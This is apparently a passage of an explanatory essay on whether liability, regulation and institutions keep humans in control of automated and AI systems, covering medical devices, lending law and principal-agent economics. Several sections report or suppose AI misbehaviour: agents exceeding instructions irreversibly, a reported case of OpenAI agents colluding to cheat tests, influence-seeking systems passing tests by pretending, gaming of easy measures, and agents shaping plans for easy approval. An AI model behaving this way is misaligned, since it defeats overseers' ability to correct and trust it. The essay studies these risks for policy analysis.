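A liability rule that seems to discourage automation could encourage a maker to automate further. But the maker will probably try cheaper options first, such as monitoring drivers more closely and switching the system off when they look away. One jury's division of blame in one crash is also a weak guide to what other juries will do.

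There is also little sign that the verdict has discouraged driver-supervised systems. In April 2026, eight months after the verdict, S&P Global described Ford, General Motors and Rivian as expanding their hands-free systems, and noted that American rules let companies like Tesla offer them while the driver remains liable. A payment that comes more than six years after a crash, and may be reduced on appeal, is a distant threat to a company deciding what to sell next year. Carmakers also replace their software much faster than courts decide cases about it.

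### Companies that answer for their software

When a company uses AI to deal with customers, there is usually no driver who could be held liable. Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about a fare, was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites this ruling alongside one from the same year by a federal court in California. That court let a claim proceed that Workday, which supplies AI software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employer's agent. It did not decide whether the claim was justified, but it accepted that a supplier might be liable for software that another company uses.

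The Air Canada ruling removed a defence but gave airlines little reason to put staff back in charge. An airline that has to honour its chatbot's promises may still let the chatbot answer customers unsupervised, because honouring an occasional wrong fare costs less than paying employees to check every reply. The customer was also unusually well placed to complain, knowing which company's chatbot had given the wrong answer and what the mistake had cost.

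A harder case, which troubled Vladeck, is a machine that does something its makers neither intended nor expected. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, traces the idea of a "responsibility gap" to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. On that view, manufacturers are responsible for defects because they control what they make. If a machine learns to act in ways they cannot foresee, it seems unfair to blame them, and society has to choose between banning the machine and accepting that nobody is responsible.

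Blycha and colleagues think that the unpredictability of AI agents makes their owners more answerable. In negligence cases, courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not exactly how it happened. Published reports describe AI agents that exceeded their instructions and did things nobody could undo, so a company that deploys an agent ought to know that this may happen, even if it cannot tell when or how. The European Union's revised directive on product liability points in a similar direction. It includes a product's ability to keep learning after the maker has put it on the market among the factors for deciding whether the product is defective.

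This answer to Matthias seems right for ordinary damages. A dog owner cannot predict whom the dog will bite, but knows that dogs bite. But the argument relies on older cases about other kinds of accident, so it is a forecast of how courts will rule on AI agents. It is also weaker in criminal law, which is Krook's concern, because prosecutors often have to show what somebody knew or intended.

Even if courts accept the argument, that would not necessarily preserve human sign-off. Blycha and colleagues conclude that no responsible director could authorise an AI agent without measures that limit its authority and allow the company to revoke it. They propose a registry that links every agent to a legally responsible person or company, with software that checks the agent's actions against legal rules as it works. Lawyers would in effect record their judgement in advance, and no one would approve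 individual decisions.

### Releasing agents before the law was settled

Companies began selling AI agents before the law had settled who would be liable for the harm they caused. Kolt notes that in late 2024 Anthropic released an agent that could operate a computer, and that in January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which could order groceries and book flights. He still lists liability for an agent's harm among the open legal questions. These releases count against any claim that uncertainty about liability would keep companies from selling autonomous systems at all. They count less against the narrower claim that companies would hold back where the harm could be great, since a mistaken grocery order costs little to fix.

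Kolt also doubts that the usual ways of controlling an agent (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work well on AI systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale nobody can follow. Liability relies on all three. A firm has to notice that an agent is taking risks before the threat of damages can persuade the firm to address them.

A firm may not know that it has delegated anything. Blycha and colleagues write that employees at most organisations now use AI agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge, though they offer this as their understanding and give no figures. If they are right, it undermines the deterrence argument's assumption that the company chooses how much to delegate. An employee who gives an agent access to his work email makes that choice for the company, although he will rarely have to pay for the result. The law can respond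 by holding directors responsible for what they ought to have known, as Blycha and colleagues believe it already does. That would give boards a reason to look for unapproved agents, though not necessarily to ban them.

Stricter liability rules could have a stronger effect. Blycha and colleagues say it is unsettled whether a company should be strictly liable for its AI agents. They warn that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents at all if companies had no practical way to manage the exposure, such as insurance. Vladeck, by contrast, expected that insurance for driverless cars might cost very little. Much of the difference comes from how well insurers can predict losses. Car crashes are frequent and broadly alike, so an insurer can estimate next year's claims from last year's. A company's agents may cause many small losses and, rarely, an enormous one, and records of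 the small losses are little help in pricing the large one. On Blycha and colleagues' view, liability would severely restrain autonomy, but only under a rule whose adoption is still in question.

Krook's proposals show how such a rule might also shift the burden onto people with little control. He imagines an AI agent that commits a crime by hiring human "taskers" through online labour platforms, each of whom sees only a small part of the plan. The agent cannot have a guilty mind, the taskers may not know they are taking part in a crime, and the user may have asked for something legal. A harmless version of this arrangement already exists on a platform called RentAHuman, where one agent advertised for someone to meet its user at a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi.

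Krook wants strict liability for users and taskers where the risks are common knowledge, and separate strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm. The rule for taskers might discourage people from accepting suspicious jobs. But it would also put the lowest-paid person in the scheme in roughly the same position as Vasquez, answering for a system someone else designed, but without her power to stop it.

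On 16 November 2026 the State of California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models, including an incident in July at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled the public about its safety. No court has ruled on these allegations. Liability is supposed to deter companies like OpenAI, which have a great deal of money to lose and lawyers to warn them. If the state proves its case, the threat of liability will have failed to make OpenAI careful enough even while it was still testing its models.

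## Why did regulated industries keep human sign-off?

Liability takes effect after something has gone wrong, but in medicine, aviation and lending, other rules apply long before that. Licences determine who may give a drug or fly an airliner, regulators decide whether a machine may be sold and on what terms, and insurers' price lists affect which methods are profitable. Professional bodies defend their members' role in the work, and some laws entitle people to have a human review decisions about them.

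Critics who expected institutions to keep control of AI can cite all of these rules. But a rule that requires a specialist in the room may protect the patient, the specialist's income, or both. If it protects patients, regulators have a reason to relax it once a machine is good enough, so it would only delay the delegation that Sotala predicted. If it mainly protects specialists, it could remain however good the machine becomes. Two medical devices of the 2010s, one for sedating patients and one for detecting eye disease, faced most of these rules.

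### A sedation machine with an anaesthetist on site

American doctors had two usual ways to sedate a patient for a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. A nurse could give a benzodiazepine and an opioid under the gastroenterologist's direction, or an anaesthetist (a specialist doctor or specially trained nurse) could give propofol, which acts and wears off quickly. Propofol leaves less room for error because a little too much can interfere with breathing. Under its American label, only people trained in general anaesthesia who were not also carrying out the procedure should give it.

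Gastroenterologists petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, to delete that sentence from propofol's label. The American Society of Anesthesiologists sent its immediate past president to the hearing in November 2005, according to its *ASA Testifies Before FDA on Safe Use of Propofol* (2005). The restriction was still on the label eight years later. *Analgesia without sedatives during colonoscopies* reports that most states also let only anaesthetists use the drug.

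As propofol became more popular, anaesthetists got more of the work. *Developments in procedural sedation for adults* reports that their share of American outpatient colonoscopies rose from 16.7% in 2006 to 58.1% in 2015, at considerable expense and with little effect on measures of quality. Health insurers tried to restrict what they would pay for. A way to use propofol safely without an anaesthetist would clearly have saved money.

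Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, built a machine called Sedasys to sedate patients. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how it worked. The medical team entered a dose rate, and Sedasys calculated a first dose from the patient's weight, delivered it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. It monitored blood oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also tested alertness by making a sound or vibration and checking whether the patient squeezed a handset in response. If the oxygen level fell to 92%, the machine paused the drug and later resumed at a lower rate. If the patient stopped breathing, it cut off the drug until a clinician restarted it. The medical team therefore still chose the dose, and the changes Sedasys made by itself were mainly reductions.

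In the company's main trial, colonoscopy patients sedated with Sedasys had less severe drops in blood oxygen than those given older drugs by a nurse, measured by the frequency, duration and depth of the drops. Sedasys patients also recovered faster, and doctors were more satisfied with the sedation. However, deeper sedation than intended was more common with Sedasys, and some patients briefly stopped responding. The trial did not compare the machine with an anaesthetist, so it could not show whether Sedasys was a safe substitute for one.

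In May 2009 a panel of outside advisers voted 8–2 to recommend approving Sedasys with conditions, as Pink Sheet's *J&J Appeals FDA "Not-Approvable" Letter For Sedasys Sedation System* reported. The FDA, which does not have to follow such votes, refused approval. It argued that the episodes of deep sedation did not support letting a wider group of people administer propofol. Johnson & Johnson had proposed extra training for them but had not tested it in a clinical study. European and Canadian regulators approved Sedasys in May 2010, three years before the FDA did.

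The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013 under strict conditions. Doctors could use it only for light to moderate sedation during colonoscopies and a similar examination of the stomach and gullet, and only on adults who were healthy or had mild illness. The person managing the sedation had to have special training and take no part in the examination. An anaesthetist also had to be "immediately available", which the FDA defined as on site and able to respond to an emergency. The company was expected to write this requirement into its contract with every hospital or clinic that bought the machine.

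The FDA also set out how Ethicon could get the last condition removed. The company was to enrol 866 patients in a study of whether trained teams responded to the machine's alarms. If independent reviewers confirmed that a team had failed to respond to even one alarm, the restriction might have to stay. A second study was to count how often an anaesthetist had to rescue a patient. The FDA now lists both studies as terminated, and the alarm study stopped at 51 patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*. As a result, nobody collected the evidence that could have let clinics use Sedasys without an anaesthetist in the building.

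### Who opposed it and who would have paid

The American Society of Anesthesiologists publicly supported the FDA's refusal to approve Sedasys, Johnson & Johnson's computer-assisted sedation device. Its objections included a lack of safety data and limits on what the device could measure (Becker's ASC, *ASA Responds to FDA’s Rejection of Johnson & Johnson’s Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*). After the FDA approved the device, the society set up a committee to review the conditions of use and planned to meet the company about supervision, training and the follow-up studies (Becker's ASC, *ASA Launches Response to FDA’s Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System*).

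The FDA justified its condition by the deep sedation in the company's own trial, and that justification did not depend on anaesthetists' complaints. The society's members did have a great deal to lose, which makes the condition look like a profession defending its income. But Gapinski reported in April 2016, a month after the company announced it was withdrawing the machine, that even Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who chaired the society's committee on Sedasys, said he was disappointed by the withdrawal.

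Gapinski (2016) describes a payment problem that would probably have hurt Sedasys even without the anaesthetists' opposition. A clinic typically received one fixed payment for a colonoscopy, which had to cover equipment, supplies and drugs. An anaesthetist who came in to give propofol was paid a separate professional fee. Sedasys cost $150 to $200 a case, against $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthetist, so using it would have saved $400 to $1,850. But the saving would have gone to whoever paid the professional fee, while the clinic had to cover the cost of each Sedasys case from its fixed payment and also buy the machine, for up to $200,000.

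A hospital that used the older drugs had little reason to switch either. Loma Linda University Medical Center in California first used Sedasys for every colonoscopy patient who met the FDA's criteria. It found that the disposable parts added to the cost of each case and setup took longer, so it reserved the machine for patients who were hard to sedate in the usual way. Michael Volk, its head of gastroenterology, thought more hospitals might start using Sedasys if Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid for anaesthesia separately from the procedure.

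Johnson & Johnson announced the withdrawal of Sedasys in March 2016, during a wider reorganisation of its medical device business. It never released sales figures, but an insider told the Wall Street Journal that interest had not met expectations. Only four hospitals or clinics took part in the first rollout. One of them, Virginia Mason in Seattle, had used Sedasys in more than 8,000 procedures and reported that it was more efficient and patients were happier with it. Its head of gastroenterology said the company had told the hospital that its reasons for the withdrawal were purely economic.

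Sedasys also had faults of its own. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* attributes its failure to software that could lower the level of sedation but not raise it, dosing that was too slow for short examinations, and the FDA's limit of moderate sedation, which satisfied neither patients nor doctors. Ethicon had also started a recall in May 2015, which ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* lists as Class 1, the FDA's most serious category. The company denied that safety influenced its decision to stop selling the machine. A director of anaesthesia services suspected that some clinics feared lawsuits. Each state sets the limits of what nurses may do, so SGNA's *SEDASYS’ Impact on GI Nursing* reminded members of the gastroenterology nurses' society to check their state's rules before operating the machine.

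With so many causes, it is hard to say what would have happened under different rules. The requirement to keep an anaesthetist on site weakened the business case, because a small clinic would have had to pay for the person the machine was meant to replace. The payment rules weakened it further. Sotala expected competition to force firms to delegate, but this works only if the firm that delegates keeps some of the savings, and a clinic could lose money on Sedasys even if it saved other people a thousand dollars a case.

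The way insurers paid protected human control largely by accident. An insurer that wanted Sedasys in every clinic could have paid $300 extra per case and still saved money whenever the machine replaced an anaesthetist. Insurers were already trying to cut spending on anaesthetists, and a better machine might have persuaded them to change how they paid.

### An eye test without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is treatable if doctors catch it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR is a program that analyses photographs of the retina and reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should therefore see an eye specialist. In April 2018 it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed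 to give a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image.

The trial behind this decision enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten primary-care practices. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the practices' own staff took the photographs after about four hours of training. Professional photographers also took images covering more than twice as much of the retina and scanned its thickness. Expert readers at the University of Wisconsin graded these images and scans without seeing the program's answer. The authors' affiliations include IDx, the company that made IDx-DR, so the trial was not independent, although its designers had set the targets in advance and discussed them with the FDA.

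In all, 819 people had both a usable result from IDx-DR and a grade from the expert readers.

| | Expert readers found the disease | Expert readers did not |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR reported the disease | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR reported no disease | 25 | 556 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom a test detects, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears. After statistical adjustment, the program's sensitivity was 87.2%, against a target of 85%, and its specificity was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. Only 198 people in the trial had the disease, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 82%. By the counts in the table, the program would have sent 238 people to a specialist, 65 of them unnecessarily. Of the 581 people it cleared, 25 (about 4%) had the disease.

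Abràmoff and colleagues compared these figures with earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examined patients' eyes and found only 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases identified by the same grading standard. The comparison is loose because the studies involved different patients, but the program did not have to be perfect to beat ordinary practice. It also detected 37 of the 38 cases that threatened sight. Its weaker results came from less severe cases, where the next yearly test is more likely to catch a mistake before it does lasting harm.

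The FDA let IDx-DR work without a specialist nearby but did not allow this for Sedasys, probably largely because an oversedated patient may need help within minutes, whereas retinopathy usually develops over years. IDx-DR also has a much smaller job. It decides whether someone should see an eye doctor, who then decides about treatment. It looks for only one disease. In the trial, it did not refer 6 of the 11 people whose eyes had a possible sign of glaucoma, another cause of blindness. An ophthalmologist might have noticed the sign.

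The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability for the program's results in its contracts, so the family doctor is not liable for them. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the arrangement innovative but exceptional. Volvo made a similar promise in 2015, but its cars were not on sale, while clinics could use IDx-DR. Accepting liability also makes commercial sense for the maker, since a family doctor who cannot read retinal images would be unlikely to accept it for a program that does.

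So IDx-DR had the regulator's permission, a maker that took on the liability and, from January 2021, its own billing code, but it has still spread slowly. Sylvia (2024), in *AI imaging helps enhance early diabetic retinopathy detection and improve patient outcomes*, describes a study that searched for the code in the records of more than 107 million patients at 62 healthcare organisations and found that few providers had adopted AI tests. Fewer than 5% of the patients with diabetes had received any eye imaging, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy*. In American claims data reported by Eyes On Eyecare (2025), providers used the code 3,440 times among 154,136 records of eye imaging for diabetes, or about 2%. The manufacturer says that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. Both figures could be right if most clinics use it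 rarely or do not always bill under the code.

Setup work and low payment seem to be bigger reasons than doctors' resistance. Family doctors lose no work to IDx-DR, and eye specialists gain referrals. But KFF Health News reports that Stanford's health system took about a year to fit an AI eye test into its computer and security systems, and that staff needed practice to take photographs the program could use. Medicare set its payment at $45.36 a test in 2021, while private insurers negotiated a median price of $127.81. At Medicare's rate, a practice with few diabetic patients may not earn back the cost of a camera and a subscription.

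Other companies have since released tests of the same kind. For one of them, EyeArt, a review of 17 studies and 162,695 examinations found a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 81%, according to Eyes On Eyecare. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reports three trials of another, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in total. Regulators have evidently not closed this route to autonomy, at least for narrow tasks. But clinics may leave an autonomous system unused for reasons unrelated to a wish to keep humans in charge, so slow uptake is poor evidence that institutions are holding on to control.

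### Software that a clinician can check

Makers of medical software can avoid much of what IDx went through if they leave the decision to a clinician. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device, so the FDA does not review it. To qualify, the software must let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, which is one reason IDx-DR needed the FDA's permission.

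Congress made autonomy more expensive without forbidding it. A company with a program that suggests drug doses, for example, can leave the final choice to a doctor and start selling, or remove the doctor and face trials, reviews and possibly years of delay. Most companies will keep the doctor. But the exemption requires only that the doctor be able to review the program's reasoning, and a busy doctor may seldom do it. The rule therefore gives companies much more reason to keep a human in place on paper than to make sure that person has time to think.

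Radiologists, who interpret X-rays and other scans, became the best-known test of whether AI would replace a medical profession. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The ten years are nearly over, and hospitals still compete to hire radiologists. In her 2025 essay *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Deena Mousa reported that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology posts that year.

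Hinton was predicting what programs would be able to do, and on that he was less wrong than the number of radiology jobs suggests. Programs now match specialists at spotting many specific findings in test images. Mousa argues that many of these programs do worse in real hospitals than in tests, that regulators and insurers have been reluctant to approve or pay for systems that work without a radiologist, and that radiologists spend much of their time on tasks other than reading images, such as talking to doctors and patients. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had been talking only about reading images.

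The episode partly supports the critics of the 2010s, because rules and payment helped keep radiologists reading scans. But the programs were also too narrow to do the whole job. A hospital that uses one program to find bleeding in the brain and another to find broken ribs still needs someone to notice everything else. Systems with much broader abilities would remove that reason for keeping radiologists and leave only the rules.

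### Two pilots in the cockpit

Airline pilots leave most of the flying to an autopilot, yet American rules require at least two pilots on every airline flight. They act as humans on the loop, watching each other and the aircraft and taking over when something goes wrong, but they don't sign off on the autopilot's individual corrections as humans in the loop would.

Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot watch the controls during the cruise while the other rests, so that airlines could fly long routes with a smaller crew. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of this idea and of flights with only one pilot on board. The study, published in 2025, concluded that there was too little evidence that the reduced crew would be as safe as today's with current cockpits. A pilot alone at the controls might fall asleep or become ill unnoticed, a colleague woken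 in an emergency would need time to become fully alert, and nobody would be there to catch the first pilot's mistakes.

Pilots' unions oppose smaller crews, as anaesthetists opposed Sedasys, and again the regulator had its own reasons. EASA asked whether a reduced crew could be as safe as the existing one, a test that better automation might eventually pass. Flight engineers, once common as the third crew member on airliners, kept their jobs only as long as regulators thought the role made flights safer. New jets automated much of their work. The American pilots' union fought to keep three people in the cockpit, but in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two could fly the new aircraft safely, and flight engineers gradually disappeared.

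### A right to a human decision

In lending and other consumer business, the person affected may have a legal right to a human decision. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automatically refusing an online loan application is a standard example.

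The law allows exceptions when automating such a decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. A bank could therefore let a program decide on every loan and employ a few staff to deal with complaints, so humans would look at few decisions if few people complained.

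Companies also had a simple argument that Article 22 did not apply to them. In the lending example, they could say the decision was not solely automated because a loan officer made it, even if the officer always followed the program's score. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a version of this argument in December 2023. A lender had turned down a woman in Germany after getting her score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the agency and the lender could divide the work in a way that left the woman without protection.

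The ruling means that a signature at the end of the process may not be enough. Courts will have to look at how far the score determined the outcome, which is hard to judge from outside. A lender that approves 98% of applicants with high scores and rejects 98% of those with low ones might be following the score blindly, or the score might simply be good. Lenders can comply either by giving more weight to the human's judgement or by accepting that the decision is automated and relying on one of the exceptions.

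### Sign-off in 2025 and 2026

In September 2026 California adopted a law against letting an AI system decide by itself to fire someone. As with the German credit scores, its effect will depend on how much a manager has to do beyond agreeing with the system. Employers whose managers already approve every dismissal may have little to change.

The European Union's AI Act imposes a wider duty. Makers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medicine, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, guard against relying on it too much, and override or disregard it. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision in advance. The duty was due to start applying in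 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Even rules that are in force may preserve human sign-off only in form. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can make matters worse by making it seem acceptable to use faulty algorithms. He wanted agencies to have to show that an algorithm was suitable, and that the proposed oversight worked, before they used it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make oversight harder because they take many steps, produce more material than a person can read, and ask for approval so often that users stop paying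 attention. People who supervise instead of doing the work also gradually lose the skills they need to notice mistakes. If developers then train the agent on careless approvals, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, which would at least give regulators something to measure. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence on AI agents consists of early studies and users' own accounts, so it does not establish how quickly reviewers get worse. But the argument is a serious objection to counting signatures as proof of control, and it applies to Article 22 and the AI Act as much as to the doctor who is free to review a program's reasoning. The two-pilot rule is less open to this objection, because airlines regularly test their pilots in simulators on emergencies that the autopilot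 cannot handle.

Utah, by contrast, announced a trial in January 2026 in which an AI system from a company called Doctronic renews routine prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each renewal. Utah did not first have to change its general law on who may prescribe, because a state office can relax existing rules for AI trials. The trial covers only renewals, where a doctor has already chosen the drug, and excludes riskier medicines such as controlled drugs. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system worked without them.

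That check resembles the alarm study that Ethicon never finished. Utah asks for less evidence, but a mistaken renewal is usually easier to correct than a propofol overdose. If the trial goes well, other states will face pressure to allow the same, since it saves patients a visit and doctors some dull work.

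## Can people control an agent more capable than they are?

A doctor who checks the prescriptions that Doctronic's system renews could have written them herself. People who hand work to an AI system will not always be able to check it this well. A bank might let a program choose its borrowers because the program does it better than any loan officer. Nobody at the bank could then tell whether a surprising decision was a mistake or a good judgement the staff had missed.

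Hanson, the economist who expected owners to keep delegated power within bounds, thought that people had long relied on agents more capable than themselves. Patients cannot do their surgeons' work, and most shareholders could not run the companies they own. Economists have studied such arrangements for decades, and Hanson argued in 2019 that none of their findings suggested that more capable agents leave the people they work for worse off.

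### The cost of not seeing everything

A principal usually hires an agent because she lacks the time or skill to do the job, so she cannot see everything the agent knows and does. Kolt distinguishes what she cannot see before hiring, such as how competent an applicant is, from what she cannot see afterwards, such as whether he did the work properly.

In an example with invented figures, a shop owner hires an agent to run an advertising campaign that is worth 100 to her if it succeeds. The probability of success is 0.8 if the agent works hard, which costs it 10 in time and trouble, and 0.4 if it idles. The owner can see whether the campaign succeeded, but she cannot tell from this whether the agent worked hard, because the campaign can succeed or fail either way. She can pay a bonus for success but cannot fine the agent for failure, so its pay never falls below zero.

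If the owner could watch the agent, she would pay it 10 for hard work and keep 80 − 10 = 70. Since she cannot, an agent on a fixed fee of 10 would take the money and idle, so she has to offer a bonus, b, that makes the work worthwhile. The agent expects 0.8b − 10 if it works and 0.4b if it idles, so it works only if the bonus is at least 25. With a bonus of 25, it expects to earn 20 for effort that costs it 10. The other 10 is its *agency rent*, the amount an agent earns above its costs because the principal cannot see everything it knows and does. The owner expects 80 from the campaign, pays an average of 20 and keeps 60. Without a bonus, she would expect to keep 40.

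Competition would not remove this rent. A rival could offer to run the campaign for a bonus of 20, but the owner would know that with that bonus the rival would gain 8 by idling and only 6 by working.

Sometimes the owner does best to let the agent idle. Suppose the campaign would succeed with a probability of 0.6 even if the agent did nothing. Effort would then add so little that the bonus would have to be 50 to motivate it. The owner would expect to pay 40 and keep 40, but she could expect to keep 60 by paying nothing. The agent would then earn no rent, but she would still get 10 less than the 70 she could have had by watching it work.

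### Christiano's slow loss of control

Hanson was responding to Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano imagined a world in which AI systems do much of the work of companies and governments, but nobody has solved "intent alignment", the problem of getting a system to try to do what people want. He thought people might then lose control without a surprise attack by a single powerful machine.

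One of Christiano's worries was that machine learning does best at goals whose results can be measured soon, because it relies heavily on trial and error. A system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work, but trial and error will not help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Christiano expected the gap between the two kinds of goal to widen as systems improved. Police forces would cut reported crime by suppressing complaints, and investors who wanted to do good would pay advisers who merely convinced them that they had. A bank might reward its lending program for a low default rate, and the program could achieve one by lending struggling borrowers the money to repay their last loan.

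Christiano thought people would deal with such failures for a while by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. Eventually, he thought, this work would become too complicated for them, and they would have to leave it to systems that were themselves pursuing something easy to measure. He conceded that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying or the principal-agent problems of human institutions, and that people really would get richer for a time.

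Christiano also feared that training would produce systems that seek influence. Developers keep the versions of a system that score well, and a version that seeks influence will score well because that is how it gets more influence. He did not know how often this would happen. He had some hope, because developers improve systems gradually and might get one that broadly does the right thing before any version is sophisticated enough to pass by pretending. But he thought influence-seeking systems would be very hard to remove once established, because they would behave well on whatever test people used. They would stay useful until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack made many automated systems fail at once, and then they would have no more reason to cooperate.

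### Do abler agents take more?

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson understood Christiano to predict that agents' rents, and the losses from their failures, would grow so much faster than their usefulness that people would end up far worse off. He knew of no research on agency that supported this. He expected rents and losses to grow roughly in line with activity, so people who did twice as much business would get about twice the value and lose about twice as much to their agents. The campaign example mostly fits this expectation.

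| Invented case | Bonus | Agent's rent | Owner keeps | Owner would keep if she could see effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original campaign | 25 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Value and cost of effort both doubled | 50 | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| Agent needs half the effort | 12.5 | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Idle agent succeeds half the time | 33.3 | 16.7 | 53.3 | 70 |
| Idle agent succeeds 60% of the time | 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 |

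Doubling the stakes doubles both the agent's rent and what the owner keeps. An agent that can do the work with half the effort leaves the owner with 70 instead of 60. But an agent that succeeds half the time without trying is harder to motivate, and leaves her with about 53. So a more capable agent can leave the owner slightly worse off even in this simple model. The losses stay small, though, which is consistent with Hanson's claim that economists typically find small ones.

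Hanson also pointed out that most of these models already assume perfectly rational agents. He reasoned that if intelligence made agents unmanageable, the problem should appear in these models, yet economists typically find "limited and modest agency rents and failures". He asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that abler managers would leave the child worse off, and he suspected the opposite.

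Hanson allowed that there might be something special about AI, but thought that anyone who believed so had to argue for it. Even then, he saw little point in working on the problem before people knew the details of the systems, and compared doing so to worrying about cars or nuclear weapons in the year 1000. He set aside a separate concern, that AI systems more useful than people might earn more, save, and end up controlling most of the world's capital. That could happen even if every system did its job faithfully.

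### What makes an agent harder to control

Hanson listed conditions under which economists have found agents harder to manage. The table shows them beside a rough comparison of AI systems and human agents, which is not Hanson's own.

| Agency is harder when... | AI agents compared with human ones |
|---|---|
| principals and other agents cannot see what the agent knows and does | Owners can record every step, but may not understand the record |
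| information about outcomes is noisy | Depends on the task: a repaid loan is easy to check, good advice is not |
| the link between effort and outcome is noisy | Probably much the same |
| principals and agents are impatient and averse to risk | Unclear for a system that nobody pays |
| agents are more unique | Copies are cheap, but few companies make the best models |
| principals can threaten more extreme outcomes | Fines and prison mean little to software |
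| agents can easily coordinate | Probably worse, since many agents may be copies of one model |

Hanson did not explain why harsher threats would make matters worse. In the campaign example they would help. If the owner could charge the agent 10 in advance and still pay the bonus of 25, the agent would just break even and she would keep the whole 70. Threats might do harm in other ways, such as by giving an agent more reason to hide its mistakes.

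Coordination among agents matters most when their owner cannot judge their work herself. She can use a second agent to check the first, but the check is worthless if the two vouch for each other. Hanson wrote as if AI agents would be no worse than people in this respect, and Drexler thought that collusion among AI systems would be fragile. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had worked together to cheat on cybersecurity tests without being asked, and that some had sacrificed their own results for the group's. It is less clear whether agents would collude if their owners had set them to catch one another, but Hanson himself lists easy coordination as a reason to expect trouble.

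### Child kings and their protectors

Stuart Armstrong, who also writes on AI risk, answered Hanson with examples of real child monarchs. Richard III was Edward V's "protector" when he deposed the boy in 1483 and then probably had him killed. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator removed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after a reign of 36 days. Adult rulers have fared badly too. The Empress Dowager Cixi, for example, put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest.

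These examples do not show that more capable advisers are more dangerous. Armstrong drew on a list of rulers deposed as children, so he was bound to find betrayals. As one reader objected, the useful comparison is whether advisers overthrew child rulers more often than adult ones, and nobody in the exchange had counted the cases.

Armstrong's main argument was that Hanson's conclusion assumes institutions or rivals will stop AI systems from abusing their power. Economists mostly study agents who work under strong institutions, where an investment manager who steals too much may go to prison. In politics, he argued, agents have betrayed their principals completely whenever they could get away with it. Armstrong thought nobody could count on such checks, but he did not argue that institutions would fail.

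A twelve-year-old heir today has trustees, auditors and courts to protect her from her managers. She can safely hire the best manager available as long as these protections work, but a manager's ability becomes a danger to her if he can outwit them. Some critics argued that liability and regulation would keep people from delegating to AI. Both are therefore also part of what Hanson needs to make delegation safe, and their record so far is mixed.

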